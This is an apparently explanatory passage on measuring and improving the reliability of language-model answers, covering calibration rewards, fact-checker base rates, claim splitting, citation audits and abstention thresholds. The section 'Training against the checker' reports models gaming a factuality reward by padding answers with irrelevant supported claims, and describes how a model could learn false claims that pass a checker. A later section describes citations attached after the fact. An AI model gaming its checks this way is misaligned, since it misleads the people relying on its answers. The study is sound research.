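Rescaling does not change the model. The alternative is to train the model to produce better ratings, using a score it can maximise only by producing the right ones.

Suppose that an answer is true with probability p and the model states q. Its expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p, so the average penalty is lowest when q = p. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. At p = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.25 for stating 0.9. Plain distance, |q − y|, isn't proper. At p = 0.7, its average is 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1, so a model trained to minimize it would learn to claim certainty.

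The Brier penalty has a loophole when the model also chooses the answer. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 costs nothing, while an honest attempt with a 70 per cent chance costs 0.21. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

reward = y − (q − y)²

With q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability. Some proper scoring rules don't have this effect. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right gets an average reward of −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0 gets 0.

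They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs from which they had sometimes removed the ones it needed. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets:

| Training | HotpotQA: right | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
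| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, rated by a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

In the second row, where nothing penalised overconfidence, the error of 0.37 equals the gap between 63 and 100 per cent, so the model seems to have claimed near certainty for almost every answer. The Brier penalty removed nearly all of that error on HotpotQA. But the model's Brier score there was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.235 it would have scored by rating every answer 0.62, so its ratings were still of fairly little use for identifying wrong answers.

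*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the reward above multiplied out. Training with it lowered the model's calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and its Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly to 35.8 per cent. Giving every answer the same rating would have produced a Brier score of about 0.23 at best, so the training did more than lower every rating.

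In another comparison, on five question sets, they also tried temperature scaling. It reduced the calibration error from 0.357 to 0.185, but 69.4 per cent of wrong answers still had a confidence above 0.5. After training, the error was 0.036 and only 3.2 per cent of wrong answers were above 0.5. (Only about a quarter of the answers were right, so a low rating for everything would also have done well on that last figure.)

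They also trained a model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning when it was unsure. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong one lost 2 points without the marker and scored 0 with it. Writing the marker therefore pays when

3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p)

that is, when p is below about 0.57. This reward teaches a model which side of a threshold it is on, which is less than a probability but comes early enough for a search to help.

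### When false claims are rare

Suppose a checker catches 90 per cent of false claims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of true ones. Here is what it does with 1,000 claims:

| False claims | Caught | True claims flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 30 | 27 | 97 | 22% |

The checker is the same in every row. Someone who tested it on a set full of errors and then used it on a good model's answers would find that most of its alarms were false. This probably helps explain why GPT-4o was usually wrong when it labelled a claim false or unverifiable in the FRANQ study.

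The same calculation can also be used to correct the rating. An alarm multiplies the odds that a claim is false by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, whatever those odds were before, so anyone who knows roughly how common errors are can estimate how likely a flagged claim is to be false. The calculation also shows that reducing false alarms can improve a checker's reliability more than catching more errors. With 30 false claims, a checker that caught all of them would still be right in only 24 per cent of its alarms. One that still caught 90 per cent of them but flagged only 1 per cent of true claims would be right in 74 per cent.

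When errors are rare, estimating how common they are requires checking many claims, since a calibration set of 1,000 claims may contain only 30 false ones. Researchers can find errors with less checking by filling test sets with hard questions, but the share of errors in those sets doesn't show how common errors are in ordinary use.

### New subjects, models and languages

In practice, the calibration set and the later answers often come from different distributions, although Guo, Pleiss and colleagues assumed they come from the same one. Damani and colleagues reported that a separate classifier had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on other datasets. The error of their own method rose from 0.03 to 0.21.

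The method's stated confidence ranked answers about as well on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.69. Only the confidence values were off, so rescaling them using a modest set of marked answers from the new subject could correct much of the error. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.58, and rescaling can't reverse that drop.

A calibration curve can fail even worse when the model or the language changes. In Althoubi's 8-billion-parameter model, switching reasoning on reversed the relationship between answer probability and correctness, so a curve fitted with reasoning off would then give higher ratings to answers that were less likely to be right. A curve fitted to Srey and colleagues' English scores would turn their much weaker Hindi scores into nearly meaningless probabilities.

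Ratings sometimes stay calibrated when the kind of question changes. The probe that Xi and colleagues trained on quiz questions stayed well calibrated on another set, where the model was much less accurate. Nobody can count on this in advance, but there is a way to detect some overconfidence without knowing the right answers. Damani and colleagues asked their model the same question several times, averaged the confidence it gave to each different answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. A model that gives 0.8 to 1986 and 0.7 to 1987 must be overconfident about at least one of them. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA and above 1 on unfamiliar sets of questions.

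Asking a model to write out its doubts before stating a number also helps a little. On the unfamiliar sets, this step lowered the error from 0.26 to 0.21 for the model trained with the Brier penalty, and from 0.46 to 0.39 for the model rewarded only for right answers. The choice of reward made a much bigger difference than the instruction.

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose 200 answers are all rated 0.7. Half are about famous people, and 90 of those are true. The other half are about obscure people, and 50 of those are true. Overall, 140 of the 200 are true, or 70 per cent, so the ratings are perfectly calibrated. But someone who asks only about obscure people sees 0.7 on answers that are true half the time.

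Narrower bins can't reveal this, because every answer has the same rating. When ratings differ, wide bins can hide opposite errors, as the first section showed, and narrow bins produce apparent errors through chance. For example, if 100 answers have perfectly calibrated ratings spread evenly between 0 and 1, sorting them into ten bins of ten will still give an expected calibration error of about 0.1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues also report the largest gap in any bin, which prevents the average from hiding one bad bin but is even more affected by chance.

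One remedy is to measure and correct each group separately. Separate measurements would show, for example, that the training by Guo, Gu and colleagues worked unevenly. Very confident errors almost vanished on Natural Questions, as they did on the other sets, but more of the wrong answers there kept medium confidence. FRANQ corrects supported and unsupported claims with separate curves, but these did not always work better than a single curve. Someone must first choose the right groups, and each group then needs its own marked answers. FRANQ needed about 120 for short answers. At that rate, ten subjects in five languages, or 50 groups, would require checking 6,000 answers by hand.

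### Questions with several right answers

The question "Who won the World Cup in 2023?" can be correctly answered with Spain (women's football), South Africa (men's rugby) or Australia (men's cricket). If a model answers Spain four times out of ten and each of the others three times, its semantic entropy is 1.09 nats. That is higher than for the model that gave three different years for the Marley museum, even though all of these answers can be correct. If the test set lists only Spain, six of the ten answers also count as errors. A calibration curve fitted to such questions would make the system give correct answers low trust ratings.

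*Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Shi, Castellucci and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect ambiguous questions from the variation among a model's answers. The model answers a question several times, and a small classifier trained on a handful of examples uses the answers to decide whether the question is ambiguous. Earlier methods that simply asked a model did about as well as guessing. The classifier was right up to 70.8 per cent of the time, so even at its best it misjudged about three questions in ten.

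Stating a claim in full avoids part of the problem. "Spain won the 2023 Women's World Cup" has one truth value, and a program can rate it without knowing which tournament the user meant. Whether the claim answers the user's question is a separate matter. Chatbots could often settle that by answering each possible meaning of the question, but they frequently don't. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

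### Facts that change

That finding comes from Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. Full Fact staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 of these questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. They judged the answers on factual accuracy, openness about sources and doubt, how current the information was, consistency over time, and fairness on civic questions.

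Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. In a few cases the answers were plainly inconsistent, and one model failed to give a coherent answer. The Open Data Institute (ODI), which has its own test of questions about British public services, has also complained of high inconsistency.

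In February 2025 the BBC had found a more obvious example of the same kind of mistake. DIGIT reported that ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as prime minister and Nicola Sturgeon as first minister of Scotland, although both had left office. Such errors can get past every signal described so far. An old page does support the claim, its publisher may be excellent, and a model trained on thousands of articles about Prime Minister Sunak will give the answer confidently and consistently.

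A claim is easier to rate if it includes a date, because "Rishi Sunak was prime minister in May 2024" will stay true. When the question is about the present, the rating should fall as the evidence ages. If an office changes hands at random, once every four years on average, the chance of no change in a year is e^(−0.25), or about 0.78. A claim about who holds the office that warranted a rating of 0.95 when the page appeared should therefore be rated about 0.74 a year later. Few facts change at such a well-known rate, and a newer page is better evidence than any formula.

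### Who decides what is true?

Calibration compares ratings with labels, and some labels are wrong. Suppose that 970 of 1,000 answers are true, and a labeller mislabels 10 per cent of the true answers and 10 per cent of the false ones. The labeller then marks 876 answers as true, of which 873 are true and 3 are false. A correct rating of 0.97 will look overconfident by 0.09, and a rating adjusted to match the labels will be too low. Because false answers are rare, only 27 of the 124 answers marked false are actually false. Rechecking the answers marked false, as FRANQ did, removes most of these errors with modest extra work.

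People can settle a museum's opening date by finding a newspaper. On other questions they disagree about what counts as settled, so it matters who judges the answers. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes institutions to do this. It distinguishes an honest system, which asserts only what it believes, from a truthful one, which asserts only what is true. The paper favours judging truthfulness because an outsider can check it without deciding what a machine believes. Since no system can always be right, the paper suggests that systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

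Adjudication bodies would use the standard to rule on particular statements that somebody challenged, and certification bodies would use it to assess whether a whole system is reliably truthful. Companies could set up these bodies themselves, or governments could require them by law.

Critics object that certifying bodies would enforce accepted opinion. A certifier in the sixteenth century would have approved a machine that prescribed bloodletting for fever and failed one that advised against it. If a model is trained under a proper scoring rule on an authority's verdicts, it gets its best expected score by stating the probability that the authority will call a claim true. A model perfectly calibrated to those verdicts will therefore repeat the authority's errors, with confidence that matches how likely the authority is to make them.

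Evans and colleagues take the danger seriously, including the risks of political capture and of beliefs slowly becoming fixed. They suggest rules that target egregious untruths rather than demand agreement, let systems propose alternative theories, avoid tying rulings closely to precedent, and leave human speech alone. These rules would protect a machine that presented the case against bloodletting as a minority view, but not one that stated outright, and correctly, that bloodletting doesn't work. Several competing evaluators would limit the harm that one politically captured body could do, though people might choose the evaluator that shares their politics.

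The objection is strongest where mistakes take a long time to show, as with claims about the causes of social problems, and weak for most dates, names and prices. It also applies to any collection of marked answers, with or without an official body. Publishing the reasons for each verdict at least lets others dispute it. Full Fact, a charity, lists its questions and reference answers in an appendix, and promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish its results in full. It has no power to certify or ban a model, though it can embarrass a company.

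### Training against the checker

A support checker can also serve as a reward, so that a model learns to write claims that pass. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their checker, VeriScore, splits an answer into claims, searches Google for each one and has a language model decide whether the results support it. They tried several rewards, and had GPT-4o compare the new answers with those of the original model:

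| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | New answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Share of claims supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and number of claims supported | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share supported, and better than the original answer | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model with the highest share of supported claims gave the least useful answers. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, said details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Each claim counted as supported, but hardly any answered the question. Rewarding both the share of supported claims and a comparison with the original answer largely fixed this, and the share was only 1.6 points lower than when it alone was rewarded.

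A more serious danger is that the model will learn to make false claims that the checker accepts. Suppose half of a model's claims are true, and a checker passes 95 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones. At first, 52.5 per cent of the claims pass. If the model learns to replace its false claims with false ones that always pass, the pass rate rises to 97.5 per cent, though half the claims are still false. A model that made only true claims would have a lower pass rate, 95 per cent.

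Chen and colleagues trained with a faster version of VeriScore and tested with the original, which used different language models, so the gains are not just the result of flaws in one program. But both versions rely on Google results and a language model's reading of them, and no person checked the answers, because of the cost. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a partial safeguard for questions with known answers: rewarding both the right final answer and the support for each reasoning step.

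This kind of training also invalidates any earlier calibration. In the example with invented figures, a claim that passed the checker was true 90 per cent of the time before training and 49 per cent afterwards, but a rating fitted before training would still be 0.9.

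## How are long answers and their citations checked?

Like VeriScore, nearly all checkers of long answers judge one claim at a time, because one rating for the whole answer says little. Suppose that an answer makes thirty independent claims, each with a 98 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all thirty are true is

0.98³⁰ = 0.55

That is only slightly above one half, yet the answer contains just 0.6 false claims on average. An answer with one wrong date and an entirely invented answer both fail a test that requires every claim to be true, but a reader would want to treat them very differently.

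Real errors aren't independent. Suppose that in 1 per cent of answers the model confuses its subject with a namesake and gets all thirty claims wrong, and that otherwise each claim has a 99 per cent chance of being true. Each claim is still true about 98 per cent of the time, but only 73 per cent of answers are free of errors. If the claims in an answer were always either all true or all false, the figure would be 98 per cent. Calculating a rating for the whole answer from the ratings of its claims therefore requires knowing how likely the errors are to occur together.

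### From a paragraph to a score

Here is an invented answer of three sentences: "Bob Marley's house in Kingston is now a museum. It opened in 1987, on the fifth anniversary of his death. It makes a wonderful day out." The standard procedure has six steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims, which each contain one piece of information. There are five: the house is in Kingston, it is now a museum, it opened in 1987, it opened on the fifth anniversary of his death, and it makes a wonderful day out.
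2. Make each claim self-contained. "It opened in 1987" becomes "The Bob Marley Museum in Kingston opened in 1987".
3. Drop what nobody can check. The wonderful day out is an opinion, which leaves four claims.
4. Find evidence for each claim. Suppose that the search returns the Daily Gleaner's report of the opening and a biography of Marley.
5. Judge whether the evidence supports each claim, using a support checker or a language model. Three claims pass and "1987" fails.
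6. Add up. The answer scores 3/4, or 0.75.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also hide a contradiction between them. The second sentence contradicts itself, because Marley died in 1981 and the fifth anniversary of his death fell in 1986. If the search had returned the Jamaica Observer article for the date and the Gleaner report for the anniversary, both claims would have passed and the answer would have scored 1.

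### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, and scored each answer as

score = (atomic claims that the source supports) / (all atomic claims in the answer)

A system's score is the average over its answers, excluding questions it declined to answer. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit to check, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average and 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

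The formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates these assumptions. Biographies and Wikipedia satisfy them fairly well, though the Wikipedia article that dated the Marley museum to both 1986 and 1987 would violate the last one.

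People did the checking at first, for about four dollars an answer. Where two of them labelled the same answers, they agreed on 88 to 96 per cent of claims, depending on the system. To save money, Min and colleagues then built programs to estimate the scores:

| System, 2023 | Score from people | Llama-based program | ChatGPT-based program | Random verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 41.1 | 47.6 | 50 |
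| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 58.7 | 65.1 | 50 |
| PerplexityAI (with web search) | 71.5 | 61.6 | 72.3 | 50 |

The paper's headline error of less than 2 per cent requires using the Llama-based program for the first two systems and the ChatGPT-based one for the third. It also measures error only in the average, so a program that wrongly accepts ten claims in a hundred and wrongly rejects ten others has an error of zero. Even random verdicts come within about eight points of the correct average for two of the three systems. The ChatGPT-based program judged single claims better than the Llama-based one, which made it more useful for finding which sentences to distrust, but its mistakes didn't cancel out because most of them were in accepting unsupported claims.

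*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, which checks claims against Google results instead of Wikipedia, and LongFact, a set of about 2,300 prompts on 38 topics. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, reads the short extracts that Google displays, and repeats this up to five times before giving a verdict. On about 16,000 claims from the FActScore biographies, SAFE's verdicts matched the human labels 72 per cent of the time. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. The human labellers were at a disadvantage because they had to rely on Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the web.

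Both tests have since become too easy for newer models. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of around 1 per cent unsupported claims on LongFact for GPT-5 models without a web browser. LongFact's subjects are mostly well documented, so the test no longer separates good models from better ones.

SAFE's reliance on extracts has also drawn criticism, because the evidence that settles a claim may be in a table or footnote that Google doesn't display. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case where more searching made the result worse. SAFE ran five searches about the film *City of God*, which returned much the same extracts, and concluded that the film had received 50 Academy Award nominations. A rival program, BAFE, ran one search, read the top five results carefully and got the right answer.

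Fan, Delsad and colleagues built a checker that opens the pages, including PDFs, and stops searching when it has enough evidence. They compared its verdicts with those of two postgraduate students, who spent about ten hours on ten answers containing some 120 claims. The students agreed with each other on 92.5 per cent of the verdicts about whether a source supported the content. The new checker's verdicts matched theirs 87.9 per cent of the time, and SAFE's matched 81.8 per cent of the time. The gap between the two programs is about seven claims, so it at most suggests that the new checker is better.

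### The splitting rule changes the score

The invented answer about the museum has one error, the year. Its score depends on how finely one cuts it:

| Unit | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that can be checked | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Atomic claims, as above | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Finer claims, adding "Marley had a house", "The museum has opened" and "Marley has died" | 6 of 7 | 0.86 |
| The four atomic claims, padded with six easy ones such as "Marley was a musician" | 9 of 10 | 0.90 |

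In the third row, the text is the same and only the rule has changed. *DecMetrics* (2025) cites earlier work showing that fact-checking results are sensitive to how the text is split into claims, and adds that a count of supported claims ignores overlap between them. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the same program split both texts. Even then, a model has an advantage if its style produces many small claims that are certain to be true.

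In the last row the model has changed its answer, and for the worse. FActScore measures precision only, so it doesn't penalise an answer for leaving out what matters or for stating the obvious. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the number of claims and the share of questions declined next to the score. SAFE's designers went further and combined precision with a form of recall. If S is the number of supported claims and K the number that a reader is supposed to want,

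precision P = S / (all claims), recall R = min(S / K, 1), F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

This penalizes answers that are too short, but it rewards padding even more than FActScore does. With K = 10, the original answer about the museum scores 0.43 and the padded one 0.90. In Chen and colleagues' training experiment, the model rewarded in a similar way, for both the share and the number of supported claims, gave the answers that the judge liked least.

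Fan, Delsad and colleagues check five random claims from each answer, partly to prevent models from gaining by saying less. Sampling doesn't solve the problem of padding, though, because five claims drawn from a padded answer will mostly be padding. A solution would have to weight claims by importance, which means no longer assuming that all claims matter equally and finding someone to set the weights.

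Splitting seems to improve the verdicts. *CREDENCE* (2026) tested an entailment classifier on five collections of claims, with and without splitting. Accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points with splitting on FEVER, whose claims are already atomic, and by 25.8 points on SciFact, whose scientific claims are complicated. The verdicts on the parts then have to be combined. The paper describes this step in one place as a majority vote and elsewhere as a strict rule under which one refuted part refutes the whole. The choice can reverse the overall verdict, as it does for the answer about the museum, which is supported under the majority vote but refuted under the strict rule.

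A claim can also be too short to split. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) examines a scheme that sorts every claim into six slots: who, what, when, where, why and how. "Marley died in 1981" leaves half of them empty, and a program that fills them anyway produces fragments too vague to check. Letting the number of parts vary with the claim avoids this. The paper's other remedy is to judge each part again alongside the whole claim.

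The order of the first two steps also matters. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) tested ways of splitting sentences against 635 that people had split by hand. The best method used Gemini 3 Pro to make each sentence self-contained before splitting it, and scored 81.8 out of 100 for overlap with the human versions. The measure counts shared words, so some of the shortfall is probably harmless rephrasing.

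### When the first claim is wrong

Min and colleagues found that all three of the systems they tested made more errors later in a biography than at the start. One explanation they offer is that biographies open with the best-known facts, such as nationality and profession. The other is that an early mistake can lead to more, because a model writes each word to fit the words before it.

Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, give an extreme example of the second. They asked Llama 3.3 five times for a biography of Rory Byrne, an engineer who designs racing cars. Three of the five answers described him as an architect. One of these also included a birth in Dublin in 1950, a firm called Baxter Byrne Associates, a tower and two awards. All eleven of its claims were false, yet fully consistent with one another.

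Repeating the question is a poor defence here. The claim that Byrne is an architect appears in three answers out of five, which gives it a support score S of 0.60, as if three witnesses had confirmed it. IUQ therefore questions the model about each claim separately, without showing it the biography:

1. The model turns the claim into a question, such as "What is Rory Byrne's profession?"
2. It answers the question several times. Here it answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.
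3. It estimates how far each answer contradicts the claim and the claims before it. The estimates were 0.5, 1 and 1.
4. The claim's faithfulness F is 1 minus the average contradiction, or 1 − 2.5/3 = 0.17.

(The separate answers were wrong as well. They exposed the model's doubt without revealing the truth.)

To account for the effect of early errors, the method carries each claim's unfaithfulness forward to later ones, with a weight that shrinks with distance:

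W(claim i) = Σ (1 − F(claim j)) × e^(−λ(i − j)), summed over all claims j up to and including i

If λ is 0.5, the 0.83 from the first claim adds 0.50 to the second claim's total and 0.31 to the third's. The paper then gives a claim's uncertainty as S × W. This formula can't be quite right as printed, because if two claims had the same W, the one supported by more answers would come out as more uncertain. The discussion of the Byrne example shows more clearly that a high W is meant to reduce the trust a claim would otherwise get from a high S.

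IUQ was tested on 50 biographies and 50 other topics, with five answers each from six models. Its average AUROC was 0.864 for the biographies and 0.740 for the other topics, compared with 0.833 and 0.723 for S alone. Most of that gain came from the separate questions. In a comparison on four of the models, carrying errors forward raised the AUROC only from 0.849 to 0.856 for biographies and from 0.733 to 0.738 for other topics. Adding up earlier failures at full strength, however distant, gave 0.812 for biographies, which was worse than ignoring them.

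So early errors spread, but a checker gains little by modelling the spread. One likely reason is that the later invented claims already score poorly when checked with their own questions. Only one of the eleven claims about Byrne had a faithfulness above 0.6. Some evidence suggests that the direction matters. Comparing the separate answers with *later* claims instead of earlier ones lowered the AUROC in 11 of 12 tests, though usually by less than 0.02. The procedure uses about 47 per cent more tokens than the nearest rival method.

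### Citation recall and precision

So far the checker has had to find its own evidence. When an answer cites sources, somebody can check whether those particular sources support it. Two measures are standard:

citation recall = (claims that their own citations support) / (all claims that can be checked)

citation precision = (citations that support the claim they are attached to) / (all citations)

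Suppose the answer about the museum makes four claims. It cites the Wikipedia article for the location and again for the house being a museum, both the Jamaica Observer and Cedella Marley's Facebook page for the year 1987, and the Facebook page alone for the anniversary. The citations support three of the four claims, so recall is 0.75. Three of the five citations support the claim they are attached to, so precision is 0.60.

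A system could raise its recall by citing every page it found after every claim, but its precision would fall sharply. If it cited only one page for one safe claim, it could get perfect precision with very low recall. Neither measure tests whether a claim is true, so the false claim about 1987 counts in the system's favour on both, because it appears in the Observer.

The rule for splitting sentences into claims also affects these figures. Suppose the sentence "It opened in 1987, on the fifth anniversary of his death" ends with one citation, to the Observer article. If a program splits the sentence in two and applies the citation to each half, the article supports one claim but not the other. A strict judge of the whole sentence would count it as unsupported.

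### What audits have found

Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang ran the first large audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, in 2023. People checked answers from four search assistants sentence by sentence. Citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of the sentences, and 74.5 per cent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. That same year, Min and colleagues found that 36.0 per cent of supported sentences in PerplexityAI's biographies had a citation, as did 37.6 per cent of unsupported ones, so readers could not use the presence of a citation to judge whether to believe a sentence.

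The main audit of medical answers is SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Their program asked seven language models 800 common medical questions, split the answers into statements, and checked about 58,000 pairs of a statement and a source. Doctors independently assessed a sample. Depending on the model, 50 to 90 per cent of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. In the best-known result, for the 2024 model GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement.

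Those two figures also show that unsupported statements cluster in some answers. If each statement had independently had a 30 per cent chance of being unsupported, an answer with five statements would have been fully supported only 17 per cent of the time. In fact, slightly more than half of the answers were fully supported.

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025 by Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested whether eight search assistants could find the source of a given text. They gave each assistant extracts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The assistants were wrong on more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries, with error rates from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. This task is harder than citing a page the assistant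 has just read.

That October, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, came closer to ordinary use. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, and serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 per cent. The broadcasters have a stake in the result, since they compete with the assistants for readers and attributions would credit them. But the result is in line with a 2026 test of Google's overviews by Oumi, a company with no such stake. In that test, most of the correct overviews contained something that the cited pages didn't support.

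### HalluHard

HalluHard is the most demanding of these tests. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on computer code. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions after each one. The instructions require citations for factual claims in every answer. The checker then opens the cited sources and fails any claim whose source doesn't exist, is incorrectly identified or doesn't support the content.

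In one example, a model-generated answer states that the SimpleQA test covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the right paper. The reference passes the check but the content fails, because according to the paper, the test's answers should not change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper existed would miss the error.

Secondhand accounts of HalluHard disagree about whether web search helps. In the paper's own results, it helps a lot on average but not everywhere. These are the percentages of failures:

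| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Results were slightly worse with search for GPT-5.2 on legal questions and for Claude on code. The average combines two different measures, since the first three columns count claims and the fourth counts whole answers containing at least one invented package, function or argument.

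Search eliminated most bad references, but many claims still had content that lacked support. On research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent for GPT-5.2, and from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent for Claude. The share whose content lacked support fell from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent for Claude, but only from 73.8 to 51.6 per cent for GPT-5.2. Unsupported content persisted partly because many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model that has seen only a paper's title and abstract can cite the right paper but still have to guess what the rest of it contains.

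More reasoning had mixed effects. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4 per cent of claims without reasoning and 25.7 per cent with the most reasoning, but it did worse at the medium setting than at the low one. Claude's failure rate stayed between 44.7 and 46.2 per cent at every setting. Both models also made more claims when they reasoned more, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

Errors carried over from one turn to the next, much as they do within a biography. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the bad references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Failure rates rose with each turn in the three subjects that required citations but fell for code, probably because the follow-up questions about code were narrower.

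These percentages are easy to misread because the paper counts a claim as a hallucination whenever its cited source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. The questions are deliberately hard, and half of those on research concern little-known papers. The test also leaves out claims without a citation, so a model that cites sources only for its high-confidence claims would score better than one that tries to cite a source for every claim. The models date from late 2025, which is old for this field. Checking whether a reference exists catches only a small part of the problem, and that finding should hold for newer models too.

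### Citations attached after the fact

Even a citation that passes every check may not show where the answer came from. A model can generate an answer from its parameters and then attach a passage that supports it.

HalluHard shows that a model can cite a paper correctly without consulting it as a reader would, though the study was designed for another purpose. Without web search, a model has no documents to consult, so all its citations come from memory. Even so, about 72 per cent of GPT-5.2's claims on research questions had a correct reference.

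This is harder to show when the passages are present, because the model might have used them. Jonas Wallat and colleagues tried in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) by adding the wording of an answer to a passage that had played no part in producing it, then checking whether the model cited that passage. By this test, up to 57 per cent of citations did not reflect real reliance on the source. The test is suggestive but not conclusive, because the altered passage does support the answer and the model could have read it there. Changing the facts in a passage is a more direct test. If the passage now gives another year and the model still answers 1986, the answer wasn't based on the passage.

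Models may rely on what they learned in training even when they can search the web. PulseAugur's *GPT-5.4*, a 2026 research news page, summarises a finding that search agents built on GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 often confirm what they learned in training instead of doing genuine research.

A citation can be useful even if the model didn't get its answer from the cited page, because a reader can still open the page and check whether it supports the claim. Lawyers and scholars also look up references for things they already believe, and readers still find those references useful.

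But the citation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model chose the page for agreeing with its claim. Suppose 80 per cent of the pages on a subject state a given claim if it is true, and 10 per cent state it if it is false. If a page picked at random states the claim, that multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 8. But suppose the model searches ten independent pages for one that agrees with it. It will almost certainly find one if the claim is true, and will find one 65 per cent of the time even if the claim is false, so the citation multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. A reader can recover most of the difference by reading the other nine pages.

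## When should a system decline to answer?

Whether to give an answer depends on its trust rating and on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and declining earns nothing. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero when

p > k / (1 + k)

Let k be the penalty for a wrong answer divided by the reward for a right one, and let p be the probability that the system's answer is right. With k = 1, as was usual when Watson pressed the buzzer, a system should answer whenever p is above 0.5. The threshold is 0.75 with k = 3 and 0.9 with k = 9. With k = 0 a mistake carries no penalty, so the system should always guess. A pub quiz and a drug dose call for very different values of k, so no single threshold suits both.

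### Error rate and share answered

Raising the threshold lowers the error rate but leaves more questions unanswered. Take 100 questions with perfectly calibrated ratings: 40 answers rated 0.95, 30 rated 0.8, 20 rated 0.6 and 10 rated 0.2. The system can stop after any of these groups:

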